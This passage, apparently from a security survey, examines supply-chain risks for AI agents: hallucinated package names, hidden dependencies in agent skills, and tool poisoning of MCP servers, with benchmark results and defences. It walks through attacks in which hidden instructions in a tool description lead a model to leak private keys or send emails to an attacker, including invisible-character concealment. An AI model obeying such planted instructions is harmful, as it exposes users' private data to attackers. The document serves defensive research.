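The existence check also passes when an old package happens to have the wrong name that the model suggested. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own machine and found that half of the bad names it flagged already existed on PyPI. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) looked up four of that paper's examples in September and found all four there. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py, while tabula formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. Raj and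 Sahu therefore add to the existence check a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry entry.

The cooldown that PyPI recommended after the LiteLLM attack would not catch tabula either, or a malicious package that has been up for more than a few days. A package with three downloads a day could stay up for a long time before anyone looks at it.

Other defences aim to stop the model from inventing names. In the comparison of eight models, giving them relevant entries from a package list cut the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the names as the model writes. Such methods need a list of valid packages, and if that list is a copy of the public registry, an attacker can add a name to it by registering a package.

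A list of package names that somebody at the company has approved avoids this weakness. An agent that may install only approved packages cannot install react-codeshift, whoever owns it, and cannot install tabula unless the reviewer made the same mistake as the model. However, somebody has to review each new package while the agent waits. Approving a name also does not control which version the agent installs, and LiteLLM would have been on many such lists in March.

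Yuan and colleagues tested a similar approach for skills, giving four open models the ten real skills closest to each request and telling them to recommend nothing else. Invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but no model found the correct skill more than 16.0% of the time. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to models answering less. However, the share of prompts without a recommendation also fell, from 73.9% to 68.0%, so the models seem to have replaced many invented skills with real but unsuitable ones. Even a correct name may not identify the right skill, since different published skills can share a name.

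A private registry protects against invented names only if the installer cannot fall back on a public one. With uv's default order, a private registry protects the company's own hotel-limits, but an invented name isn't on any private registry, so the installer goes on to PyPI and fetches whatever is there under that name. The company can prevent this by removing PyPI from the installer's sources and copying the public packages it needs into its own registry. It must also check that its registry doesn't forward unknown names to the public one, as some do. For JavaScript tools, Eriksen recommends the *--no-install* option, which makes npx run only what is already on the machine. With these settings, a wrong name produces an error message, which an agent can report.

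The registries could also reserve names that models often invent. After Spira and colleagues reported their findings, ClawHub, the marketplace that OpenClaw uses, said it was considering this for high-risk names. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior", and attributed the risk to the models and agents. Anthropic closed the report because its security programme excludes invented names, and referred the researchers to another address, from which they had received no reply when they wrote their paper. Reservation would work best for names that several models invent. Most of the invented skill names came from only one system, so a registry would have to test each new model to find them.

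## Dependencies in 1.43 million agent skills

The invented package react-codeshift appeared as a dependency only in the wording of skills. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Changguo Jia and three colleagues measured how common such dependencies are in 1,434,046 public skills, found through a registry's June 2026 listing. They report that 36.60% of the skills directly depend on a software package, an outside service or another skill, but only 1.40% of all the skills have a metadata field that could declare a dependency, such as "dependencies" or "requires". Even if every such field belongs to a skill with dependencies, at least 96% of the skills with a dependency don't declare it in their metadata.

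The skill specification still has no dependency field, so it does little to encourage declarations. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Google Cloud documents nearly the same fields for its own registry, where dependencies can appear only as free text.

Most skill authors are probably not hiding dependencies. If a skill contains an install command, anybody who reads the file can see the dependency. But a company with 200 skills needs a searchable list of dependencies, and the usual tools build such lists from package files, not from prose.

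### From a text file to a graph

Jia and colleagues wrote SkillDepAnalyzer, a program that does read prose. Suppose the expense agent's skill tells the agent to install the PDF library with pip, use the receipt-dates skill for foreign date formats, and call the currency server. The analyser first separates the metadata at the top of SKILL.md from the instructions below it, then collects clues from both, including commands and snippets of code.

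Next, the analyser decides which clues are real dependencies. It counts any package in an install command without further checks, so it would count an invented package name too. If a sentence only mentions a package, the analyser counts it only if a registry has a package with exactly that name and the context suggests the skill needs it. It looks for receipt-dates among known skills, mainly by name, repository and path, and records the currency server as a service. It records anything doubtful, such as a package in a troubleshooting tip, as a note, which the researchers leave out of their counts.

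The analyser then repeats the process. It opens receipt-dates and adds whatever that skill depends on, then looks up the PDF library's dependencies and adds the image decompressor. It keeps a list of the skills it has visited so that two skills that refer to each other don't cause an endless loop. It produces a component list that existing SBOM tools can read.

It does not trace what the services themselves depend on, so the list would include the currency server but not the exchange-rate feed that the outside firm buys.

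### How accurate the analyser is

To test the analyser, two researchers read 500 skills and recorded 1,586 dependencies. A tool's *precision* is the share of the dependencies it reports that are real, and its *recall* is the share of the real ones that it reports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A tool that reports one real dependency and misses all the others has perfect precision but an F1 close to 0. Jia and colleagues compared their analyser with five standard SBOM tools and a language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro.

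| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDepAnalyzer | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ScanCode | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Syft | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Cdxgen | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| ORT | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The overall scores aren't a fair measure of the SBOM tools, which can't report skills or services. Packages made up only 27.5% of the dependencies in the test, so even a perfect package tool would have had a recall of 0.275 and an F1 of 0.43. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, the SBOM tools score between 0.40 and 0.58, so they also do badly at finding packages, the job they were built for, when the evidence is scattered through a text file.

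The language model's score is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tried only one model, chosen partly for its cost, with one fixed prompt. The model often listed things as dependencies when a skill only mentioned them, and it missed skills that the text referred to by file path. A stronger model that could look names up in a registry might do much better.

The analyser may also be less accurate on the census than its score suggests. The researchers selected the 500 skills so that each type of dependency was well represented, and the skills had about three dependencies each. Most skills in the census have none, so there are more opportunities for false alarms. If the analyser wrongly found a dependency in 5% of the skills without one and missed nothing, the true share of skills with a dependency would be about 33% instead of 36.60%. An error of that size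 would not change the conclusion that very few authors declare their dependencies.

A second test used 100 skills that depended on other skills, in chains three to five levels deep, and the analyser again had an F1 of 0.95. The test did not cover how the analyser looks up the dependencies of packages, so the census's figures on inherited packages have less support than its figures on direct dependencies.

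### What the skills depend on

Services are the most common kind of dependency. Of all the skills, 22.25% use one directly, while 15.48% depend on a package and 8.92% on another skill. The analyser doesn't trace what services themselves depend on, so the graph is least informative about the most common kind of dependency.

A name alone often doesn't identify a skill. In the census, 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other skill, and almost all of these differ in content. If the expense skill's dependency list said only "receipt-dates", the finance director might be unable to tell which of several skills her agent uses. The entry would also need the repository, the path and a hash. Shared names also affect the analyser. It ranks the candidates when it finds several and looks for similar names when it finds no exact match, so it may follow a different skill from the one an agent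 would load.

Reuse is concentrated, which makes checking easier. Twenty skills receive 14.12% of all links between skills, and twenty packages receive about 8.8% of all links to packages. But many skills refer to one another in loops, so nobody can review one of them alone. One Bitcoin suite has 140 skills that refer to each other.

Jia and colleagues report that 30.41% of "root skills with dependencies" lead to such a loop. They presumably meant 30.41% of the 127,891 skills that depend on another skill, or about 39,000. The figure can't be a share of all 524,802 skills with a dependency, because that would be about 160,000 skills, more than the number that depend on another skill.

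### Packages that arrive through other skills

A skill called windows-95-web-designer names three other skills and no packages. The analyser followed those three skills to the skills they use and found that together they need 1,754 packages. With skills and services included, the graph has 1,938 components.

Someone who approved this skill after reading its file would have seen the names of three other skills. Opening those three would have shown a little more of the dependency graph, but the rest lies further down. Nobody is going to review 1,754 packages by hand, so the list would be useful mainly in an emergency like the LiteLLM attack.

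The graph shows what the skill can bring in, but a single task may need far less. The skill is also an extreme case. The median skill has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones, while a skill at the 99th percentile has 130 times as many.

A few such skills therefore have a large effect on the study's totals. Of the cases in which a skill brings in an npm package, 71.87% occur through another skill, as do 73.33% of the PyPI cases. These are shares of "package exposures", which seem to be pairs of a skill and a package. If so, windows-95-web-designer alone contributes 1,754 of them, as many as 877 skills that each name two packages. Most of the package links lie outside the file a reviewer would read first, but this doesn't mean that most skills have hidden packages.

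Jia and colleagues report that 22.42% of "dependency-bearing skills" get packages only through other skills, which is a better measure of how many skills are affected. This is about 28,700 skills (2% of the census) if they again mean skills that depend on another skill, or about 117,700 (8%) if they mean skills with any dependency.

The package rimraf, which deletes folders, is an example on a smaller scale. In the census, 1,495 skills name it directly and 5,160 more inherit it. Jia and colleagues write that for every skill that names it, "more than four others" carry it without naming it, but their counts give about three and a half. The ratio exceeds four only if the skills that name rimraf are counted among the others.

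### Copies, and whose skills these are

SkillsMP, the registry behind the census, lists public skills on GitHub. The census therefore misses companies' private skills, which may have tidier records or none at all. The researchers also couldn't download about an eighth of the listed skills. The registry has since grown from 1.64 million entries in June to more than four million skill files by November, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

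The census also counts every skill equally, so a test file that nobody has ever loaded counts as much as a skill with a million installations. The percentages could be different among the skills that agents actually use. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) found that a single repository had supplied 17,284 of the 138,133 skills in a separate collection, or about one in eight. If the census is similarly lopsided, the habits of a few prolific authors could shift its percentages noticeably.

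How one counts copies matters even more. Only 0.52% of the skills in the census are identical to another file. But for *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from GitHub in July and found that 50.5% were exact copies. That left about 1.88 million distinct files, not far above the 1.64 million entries in the registry a month earlier, so the registry probably leaves out most exact copies. If so, the 36.60% is roughly a share of distinct skills. The share of all skill files could be higher or lower, depending on whether people copy skills with dependencies more or less often than other skills.

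Many of the skills that share a name are probably edited copies of the same original. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a program to compare the metadata, prose and code of 137,470 skills, and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. An edited copy with no link to its source would not appear in the census as a dependency on another skill.

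If the company copies receipt-dates into its own repository, nobody else can change what its agent does by editing the original, but the copy won't receive corrections either. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, reconstructed who had copied skills from whom and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. To find out whether a reported flaw affects its copy, the company would need a record of where the copy came from, even though the copy no longer depends on that source.

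Some advice to skill authors could make dependencies harder to find. Zhang and colleagues count install instructions in a skill as a defect because they take up space that the agent needs for the task. This is reasonable if the instructions are set-up notes for people, but install commands are also among the best evidence available to SkillDepAnalyzer. If skill authors delete these commands before the format gains a dependency field, the skills will still need the packages, but fewer tools will be able to detect that.

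### Warning signs and confirmed attacks

Jia and colleagues also searched the graphs for skills that security companies had reported as malicious. Their table shows that these turned up in the graphs of 194 skills, about one in 7,400, and that 26 of the 194 (13.40%) were affected only through a dependency. The paper's text misstates this as "about 13.40% of skills" inheriting a malicious skill through their dependencies alone. Some of the cases were real, including copies of a known malicious skill that the researchers found in one repository and reported to its developers.

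The packages examined were projects that attackers had compromised in the past, including axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. Axios appears in the dependency graphs of 3,413 skills, and 3,345 of them (98.01%) inherit it only through other dependencies. These skills did not necessarily install the malicious release. Their install instructions don't specify a version, so, as with LiteLLM, exposure depends on which release is current when an agent runs them.

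Most of the other warning signs are text patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Depending on the pattern, 60% to 78% of the affected skills had the match only in a dependency. A single popular skill can account for many cases. One skill for managing GitHub repositories matched a pattern, and 44 of the 47 skills whose graphs include it inherited the match.

Jia and colleagues call these matches "audit signals rather than confirmed vulnerabilities", and other studies show that scanners can flag many more skills than look suspicious on closer inspection. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare flagged skills with the projects around them. Of 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, only 15 still looked suspicious. For instance, a command that deletes files is expected in a project for cleaning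 up disks. The model saw only excerpts of each project, so it could have missed a well-disguised attack. But two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 projects that were still available to be harmless.

Even published lists of malicious skills contain mistakes. Yang, Ying and colleagues re-examined 157 skills from one such list and confirmed malicious intent in 95. The best scanner in their tests missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, a scan of all 1.43 million skills would wrongly flag about 90,000.

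The pattern matches are therefore weak evidence of how many skills are dangerous. They are better evidence of where a reviewer would have to look, since most matches are in dependencies. That evidence is also imperfect, because harmless matches might be more common in the skills that others reuse, such as general tools for running commands.

### Graphs from an agent's source code

Besides its skills, the expense agent includes code that the company's programmers wrote to connect the models, servers and index. AgentFlow, a program by Wang and colleagues, maps agents from this kind of source code. It recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks, such as the line that creates an agent or the marker that turns an ordinary function into a tool. It then traces each name back to its definition. If an agent's tool list contains "send_email", AgentFlow finds the server that provides the tool and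 any rule requiring a person to approve its use.

AgentFlow uses these facts to draw three kinds of links, which show what components belong to an agent, where control can pass from one component to another, and where information can flow. These links can reveal a dependency between two agents that never call each other. For example, if one agent writes to a shared memory and the other reads from it, AgentFlow draws a path between them through the memory.

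On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found a median of 17 components and 28 links per project, compared with 4 components and 2 links for the better of two existing tools on each count. On a sample of 100 projects that included these 60, AgentFlow's component lists contained 1,008 relationships, while those of three other tools contained at most 107. AgentFlow finds more than these tools, but the paper gives no precision or recall for the graph, so it is unclear how much of what it finds is correct.

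An indirect check of the graph is more informative. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects and looked for paths by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive action, such as sending email or running a command. It found such paths in 238 projects. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of AgentFlow's reports and confirmed 73 as real risks. In another 25, the path existed but the action was fairly harmless, such as a calculation, so the graph was right about the path in 98 of the 100 cases.

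AgentFlow's omissions are a bigger concern. A check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The main causes were custom code wrapped around tools and tools that the program attaches only while running. Both could occur in the expense agent, where a programmer might keep the list of servers in a settings file and load it at start-up.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, traced sensitive actions in agents' code back to the inputs that could influence them. In 67 projects, Cui's program found 23,866 places where the code might run a command, change a file or do something similar. It could trace 41.15% of them back to an input. The other 59% may be free of outside influence, or the program may have failed to find the link. A company that used a graph of these links to approve an agent would have to treat a missing link as unknown.

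Source code also can't show what the agent receives from elsewhere. AgentFlow could find the currency server's address, but not the tool descriptions that the server sends when the agent connects. AgentFlow also doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code, so it couldn't have mapped McMahon's editor. If one of his skills had named the FutureSearch server, SkillDepAnalyzer would have listed the server but not LiteLLM, which the server depended on.

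Some dependencies don't exist until the agent is running. Under the Agent Skills format, an agent loads a skill's supporting files only when it needs them, and any scripts among them may then install more packages. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that the complete set of dependencies may not exist yet even when the agent activates the skill. A graph made before deployment can list the possible dependencies that someone wrote down, but not the packages a script fetched while the agent handled a particular claim.

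## Tool poisoning tests on MCP servers

The expense agent's main model receives every tool's description along with each employee's message, and a change in a description's wording can change what the agent does. Each description is therefore itself a dependency, and one that is easy to overlook because people who use an agent usually see only the tool's name or a short summary.

*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions to the model in this text. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named the attack and demonstrated it on Cursor, the code editor that McMahon was using when LiteLLM was compromised. Invariant Labs wrote a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained hidden instructions to read private files, including a login key, and to pass their contents to the tool in a spare input field. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval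 window did not show the key.

### From a description to a harmful call

In another of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, the harm came through a tool on a different, trusted server. The same could happen to the expense agent if an attacker took over the currency server and added a passage to the description of its conversion tool. The passage might claim, with a technical-sounding excuse, that all emails must go to a certain outside address.

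The agent's software copies the passage into the main model's input. An employee uploads her hotel bill, and the model reads it, checks the limit and records the claim as usual. It then calls the email tool to notify her manager, but enters the attacker's address as the recipient. The email server sends the message, with the details of her claim, to the attacker.

The company runs the email server and may have inspected every line of its code, and the server worked as designed. The log records an ordinary call to an approved tool, with only the address wrong. The currency tool doesn't have to run for the attack to work, because its description is in the model's input for every claim, including those already in euros. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's agent sent emails to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient, and it didn't mention the change outside the call itself.

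### MCPTox

These demonstrations showed that the attack could work but not how often. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MCPTox*, using 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools. They had language models draft poisoned tools for each server and checked the drafts by hand. They then gave a model a poisoned tool's description, the server's legitimate tools and a harmless request, and recorded the model's tool calls.

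The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. They counted calls to the poisoned tool itself as failures because the attack was meant to be stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures and could be dangerous in practice. However, the researchers scored the calls that models wrote, not any damage that followed.

The attacks' success rate averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for o1-mini. The 20 agents described in the paper were 16 models, four of which were run both with and without reasoning. Attacks that changed one value in a call the user wanted anyway, like the email address above, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The number of test cases is unclear. The preprint gives 1,312, but its breakdown adds up to 1,497, and the version that Wang and colleagues published in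 March 2026 gives 1,348.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the hidden instruction, so a low attack success rate in this study is not evidence that a model recognised the attack.

Wang and colleagues also tried attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in the *output* of tools. When they moved these instructions into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases against Qwen3-8b with reasoning and in none without it. MCPTox's own attacks succeeded against the same model in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.0% without it.

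This is probably because of when the model receives the text. A tool's output arrives in the middle of a task and is the newest text in the model's input, so a bare command there can look like the next step. A description has been in the input from the start, among many others, and a bare command in it has no obvious connection to the task. The MCPTox descriptions therefore also specified when to act and gave a reason. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers made the comparison on only one small model and did not test the added parts separately.

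### Other benchmarks

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran real tools and then checked for effects such as changes to a protected file. The current version covers ten models, 405 malicious tools and 2,000 attack instances. Attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average across twelve types, but those that relied only on an instruction in a tool's description succeeded 20.21% of the time.

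GPT-5 carried out 48.85% of the instructions hidden in tool descriptions, but only 0.33% of those placed in tool outputs and disguised as coming from the user. Resistance to one type of poisoning is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. A company that had tested its GPT-5 agent only with these poisoned outputs would have thought it nearly immune.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks that can involve several servers. The type of attack again mattered more than the model. Descriptions that redirected the model to a different tool worked 70.63% of the time, compared with an average of 19.05% for other poisoned descriptions.

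Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reported much higher rates in *When the Manual Lies*. They ran each of their 32 cases five times per model on an isolated machine, then inspected the machine for evidence such as new files. Attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time when the poisoned description belonged to a familiar tool and 82.8% when it belonged to a newly added one. Some of the figures can only be approximate. For example, the paper reports rates of 99.8%, but each model had 160 runs, so a single failure would lower its rate to 99.4%.

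| Study | Models | Test cases | Evidence of success | Success rate, least to most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16, in 20 settings | 1,312 | Tool calls the model wrote | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 2,000 | Changes in the test environment | 19.7% to 60.9% |
| Zong and colleagues | 13 | 245 | Automatic checks of the full run | 29.8% to 48.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 32 | Traces left on the test machine | 72.3% to 99.7% |

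The same model's results can vary widely between studies. The attacks by Liu and colleagues succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet 89.7% of the time, compared with 66.89% for the description attacks in MCP Security Bench and 31.43% for all attacks in MCP-SafetyBench. None of these rates estimates how likely a real agent is to be compromised, because that also depends on how often attackers poison the tools it uses.

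### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

All four studies suggest so. They reason that a model trained to follow instructions closely will also follow the attacker's.

MCPTox provides the most direct evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because it tests each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, because the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model less than the 32-billion one.

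In MCP Security Bench, more attacks succeeded against models that completed more of the users' tasks, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the ten models. Zong and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.57 and no significant difference between reasoning models and others.

Part of this correlation is probably an artefact of how the tests work. To carry out an attack, a model has to call the right tool with the right values, so a model that is bad at using tools will look safe. Liu and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes failed on smaller models because the models couldn't follow the instructions, a weakness that would also make them useless for legitimate tasks such as handling expense claims.

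Results on newer models contradict the general claim. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, using 45 attack scenarios and twelve set-ups. The set-ups were eleven frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and OpenAI's plain interface. Across all combinations, 22.9% of attacks succeeded.

The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 14.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5's rate was 12.4%. But Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, and Amazon's Nova Pro was the most vulnerable at 49.7%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in making its models resist such attacks. This fits the pattern, though they could not observe the training.

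Fable 5's rate may make it look safer than it is. The scenarios came from published techniques, which the newer models may have seen in training, and a real attacker could invent others. The study also did not measure how well the models did the tasks without an attack. This matters for DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was only 3.6% here but 70.9% in MCPTox and 90.0% in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

A low average success rate is also of limited reassurance if an attacker can search for a tool description that works. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases, with almost the same total number of successful attacks. This implies that at least about 85% of the attacks that worked once worked again. An attacker who found a description that worked on the expense agent could expect it to affect most claims.

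In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model correctly described the text as an injected instruction but still made the harmful call.

### What developers report about current models

AI companies publish system cards that report their tests of new models. These cover *prompt injection*, which is broader than tool poisoning because it includes instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files as well as in tool descriptions. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

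OpenAI's figures suggest that its model is still more vulnerable to attacks in material from tools than to direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in content that the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. These figures do not show how the model responds to poisoned tool descriptions in particular, and GPT-5's results in MCP Security Bench suggest that it may respond to them differently than to other content.

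Better models also don't protect against some kinds of malicious tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents. Two attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions succeeded less often on three newer models than on two older ones, with average success rates falling from 74% to 59% and from 35% to 17%. An attack that needed only the malicious tool's presence worked every time on all five models.

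### Showing, signing and scanning descriptions

Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full tool descriptions. This seems practical for the expense agent, which has only three servers. Someone at the company could read every description in an hour and would probably ask why a currency tool mentions email. It is less practical for a developer with dozens of servers, and nobody is likely to read descriptions while the agent handles claims.

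The reader must also see the same text as the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how invisible characters can hide an instruction on the approval screen but still deliver it to the model. Software can remove these characters before anybody reads the text. The technique may also be becoming less effective, since attacks disguised with Unicode characters failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's attempts.

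*Hashing* a description lets the agent's software detect whether the text has changed since somebody approved it, and a *signature* lets it check who issued the text. Both help against tools altered after approval. But if the description was already poisoned when the company approved it, the hash will still match, just as a lock file created while the malicious LiteLLM was available would have preserved it. A signature from the currency firm wouldn't help if the firm itself was the attacker.

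*Scanning* is an automated search for suspicious text. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced such a scanner ten days after the first demonstration, and *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes several more. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for typical instruction phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The phrase search accounted for all 20 catches.

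The scanner missed attacks in other languages, attacks worded as company policy, and attacks that were not in the tool description. Six of its nine false alarms were triggered by descriptions that legitimately recommended a related tool. A scanner that reads one description at a time could also miss ShareLock, an attack spread over several descriptions that is mentioned in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026).

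Using another model as a guard has had mixed results. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, but the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues tried a classifier trained to detect risky tool use. Attack success fell from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks the agents completed also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. Zong and colleagues instead added a safety warning to the user's request, which made no significant difference overall.

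### Limiting what each tool may do

The other defences depend on a person or a program detecting the bad text. The company could instead limit the damage by having the email server reject any recipient outside a fixed list of managers. The main model might still follow the bad text, but the server would not send the message.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* tested this approach by adding such lists, input checks and better logs to three servers. In one test, the attacker's address was hidden in an image. With the original server, the agent sent the message to the attacker in all five runs. In five runs with the improved server, it still sent a message each time, but never to the attacker. In broader tests, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% to zero for an email server and from 75% to 50% for a cryptocurrency server, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for a document server. The rise could be due to chance,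 since there were only 36 runs per workflow, but the company should still test its own restrictions.

A list of recipients would not stop every attack either, because a poisoned description could make the model use the wrong exchange rate and send a false amount to the right manager. The company could reduce this risk by giving the currency server to a subagent that has no other tools and returns only a number. The main model would never read the server's description, and the agent's software could check that the number was plausible. Willison has warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. This arrangement would keep the currency firm's text away from the agent that has the private data and can send it out.

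Frameworks could conveniently run some of these checks, since they pass the tool descriptions to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all eleven frameworks and found that none inspected them. Pydantic AI did block some attacks because it rejects two tools with the same name, but that rule wasn't designed as a defence against poisoning.

The researchers reported problems of this kind to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain replied that its library was supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet the servers they connect to. Leaving the vetting to users is reasonable, since a package manager doesn't guarantee that packages are safe either, but companies like the one with the expense agent can only vet the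 servers and descriptions they know about.

### What a component list records about a tool

A conventional component list could name the currency server, the firm that runs it and its link to the agent. Every entry would still be correct after an attacker poisoned the tool's description.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes a *semantic MCP-BOM*, an agent BOM that also records the text the model reads and what each tool can do. It includes each tool's description and input format, and marks sensitive inputs such as recipients. It also lists which tools read private data, which can send data out, and what checks and logs the server has. For the expense agent, it would include the currency tool's sentence about email and show that the email tool accepts any address.

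The researchers tested the format on original and improved versions of their three servers, looking for four kinds of weakness, including instructions written into descriptions. Neither a list of components alone nor a list of input formats revealed any of the 12 weaknesses. The semantic version found all 12 but also raised nine false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.727.

The component list was bound to score zero because the checks rely on fields it doesn't have. The semantic version's score is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that raised the alarm in all 24 checks would have scored 0.667. The format gives a reviewer the right text to read, but the automatic checks don't yet help much in deciding which servers are safe.

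Like AgentFlow's graphs, the semantic MCP-BOM can show that data could pass between tools, such as from one that reads private emails to one that sends messages, but not whether an email's contents ever did. *MCP Pitfall Lab* therefore lets users attach records of runs to the MCP-BOM.

A copy of a description also does not show what the text will make a model do, because that depends on the model. The same 45 scenarios almost never worked on Claude Fable 5 and worked about half the time on Nova Pro. To know how its agent responds to the currency tool's description, the company has to test that exact text with the exact model the agent uses, and repeat the test when either changes. A declared graph with versions and hashes would show when to repeat the test, if the model has a fixed version to record. Eight of the 18 models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had no dated version.

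## Servers and skills that change after approval

Suppose the company has tested its expense agent, listed every component with its version, and approved the result. The agent's configuration names one exact release of the email server, but a test by Corelight, a security vendor, suggests that naming the release may determine only a small part of the code that runs.

### One release with 15 sets of packages

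In Corelight's lab, an MCP server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks, although its configuration named the same release throughout. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including its cryptography library and the MCP development kit. The servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so malicious code in any of those packages would have had the same access.

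The workstation's AI assistants started their servers through uvx, the command that brought the malicious LiteLLM onto McMahon's laptop. FutureSearch pointed out after that attack that a project's lock file does not protect people who install its published package. For example, the email server's package metadata might require version 40 or later of a cryptography library, while its lock file specifies version 41.0.3. A programmer working on the server would use uv's project commands, which Astral says keep to the locked versions unless the programmer requests an upgrade. But uvx ignores the lock file and fetches the newest versions that the metadata allows.

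It then stores the result and reuses it, so most launches change nothing. In Corelight's lab, the assistants started one server 162 times in a week, and the store held 19 builds of that server, all from the same release and commit. Each rebuild could have picked up different packages.

Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* gives the usual advice to name an exact server version, because that version "cannot be silently swapped underneath". This is true of the server's own code but not of the packages it depends on. Narrow version ranges don't prevent unnoticed changes either. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers have published malicious code as patch releases, the smallest kind of update, which even a narrow range accepts.

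A rebuild every two days may sound too rare to matter when a malicious release is available for only two and a half hours, as LiteLLM's was in March. If rebuilds happen at random times, one machine has about a 5% chance of rebuilding in that window. For a company with 20 such machines, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 2.5/48)^20 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. Real machines often start at the same time in the morning, so the company might escape entirely or have many infections at once.

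Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetches packages from a public registry. Some do this at every launch, and others only when somebody installs the server or builds a new image of it, so not all 23 are as changeable as the server on the workstation. The sample wasn't random, and Corelight has a commercial interest in the problem. But the test is easy to repeat, and one vendor is repackaging its server after hearing from Corelight.

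### Frozen servers and missing fixes

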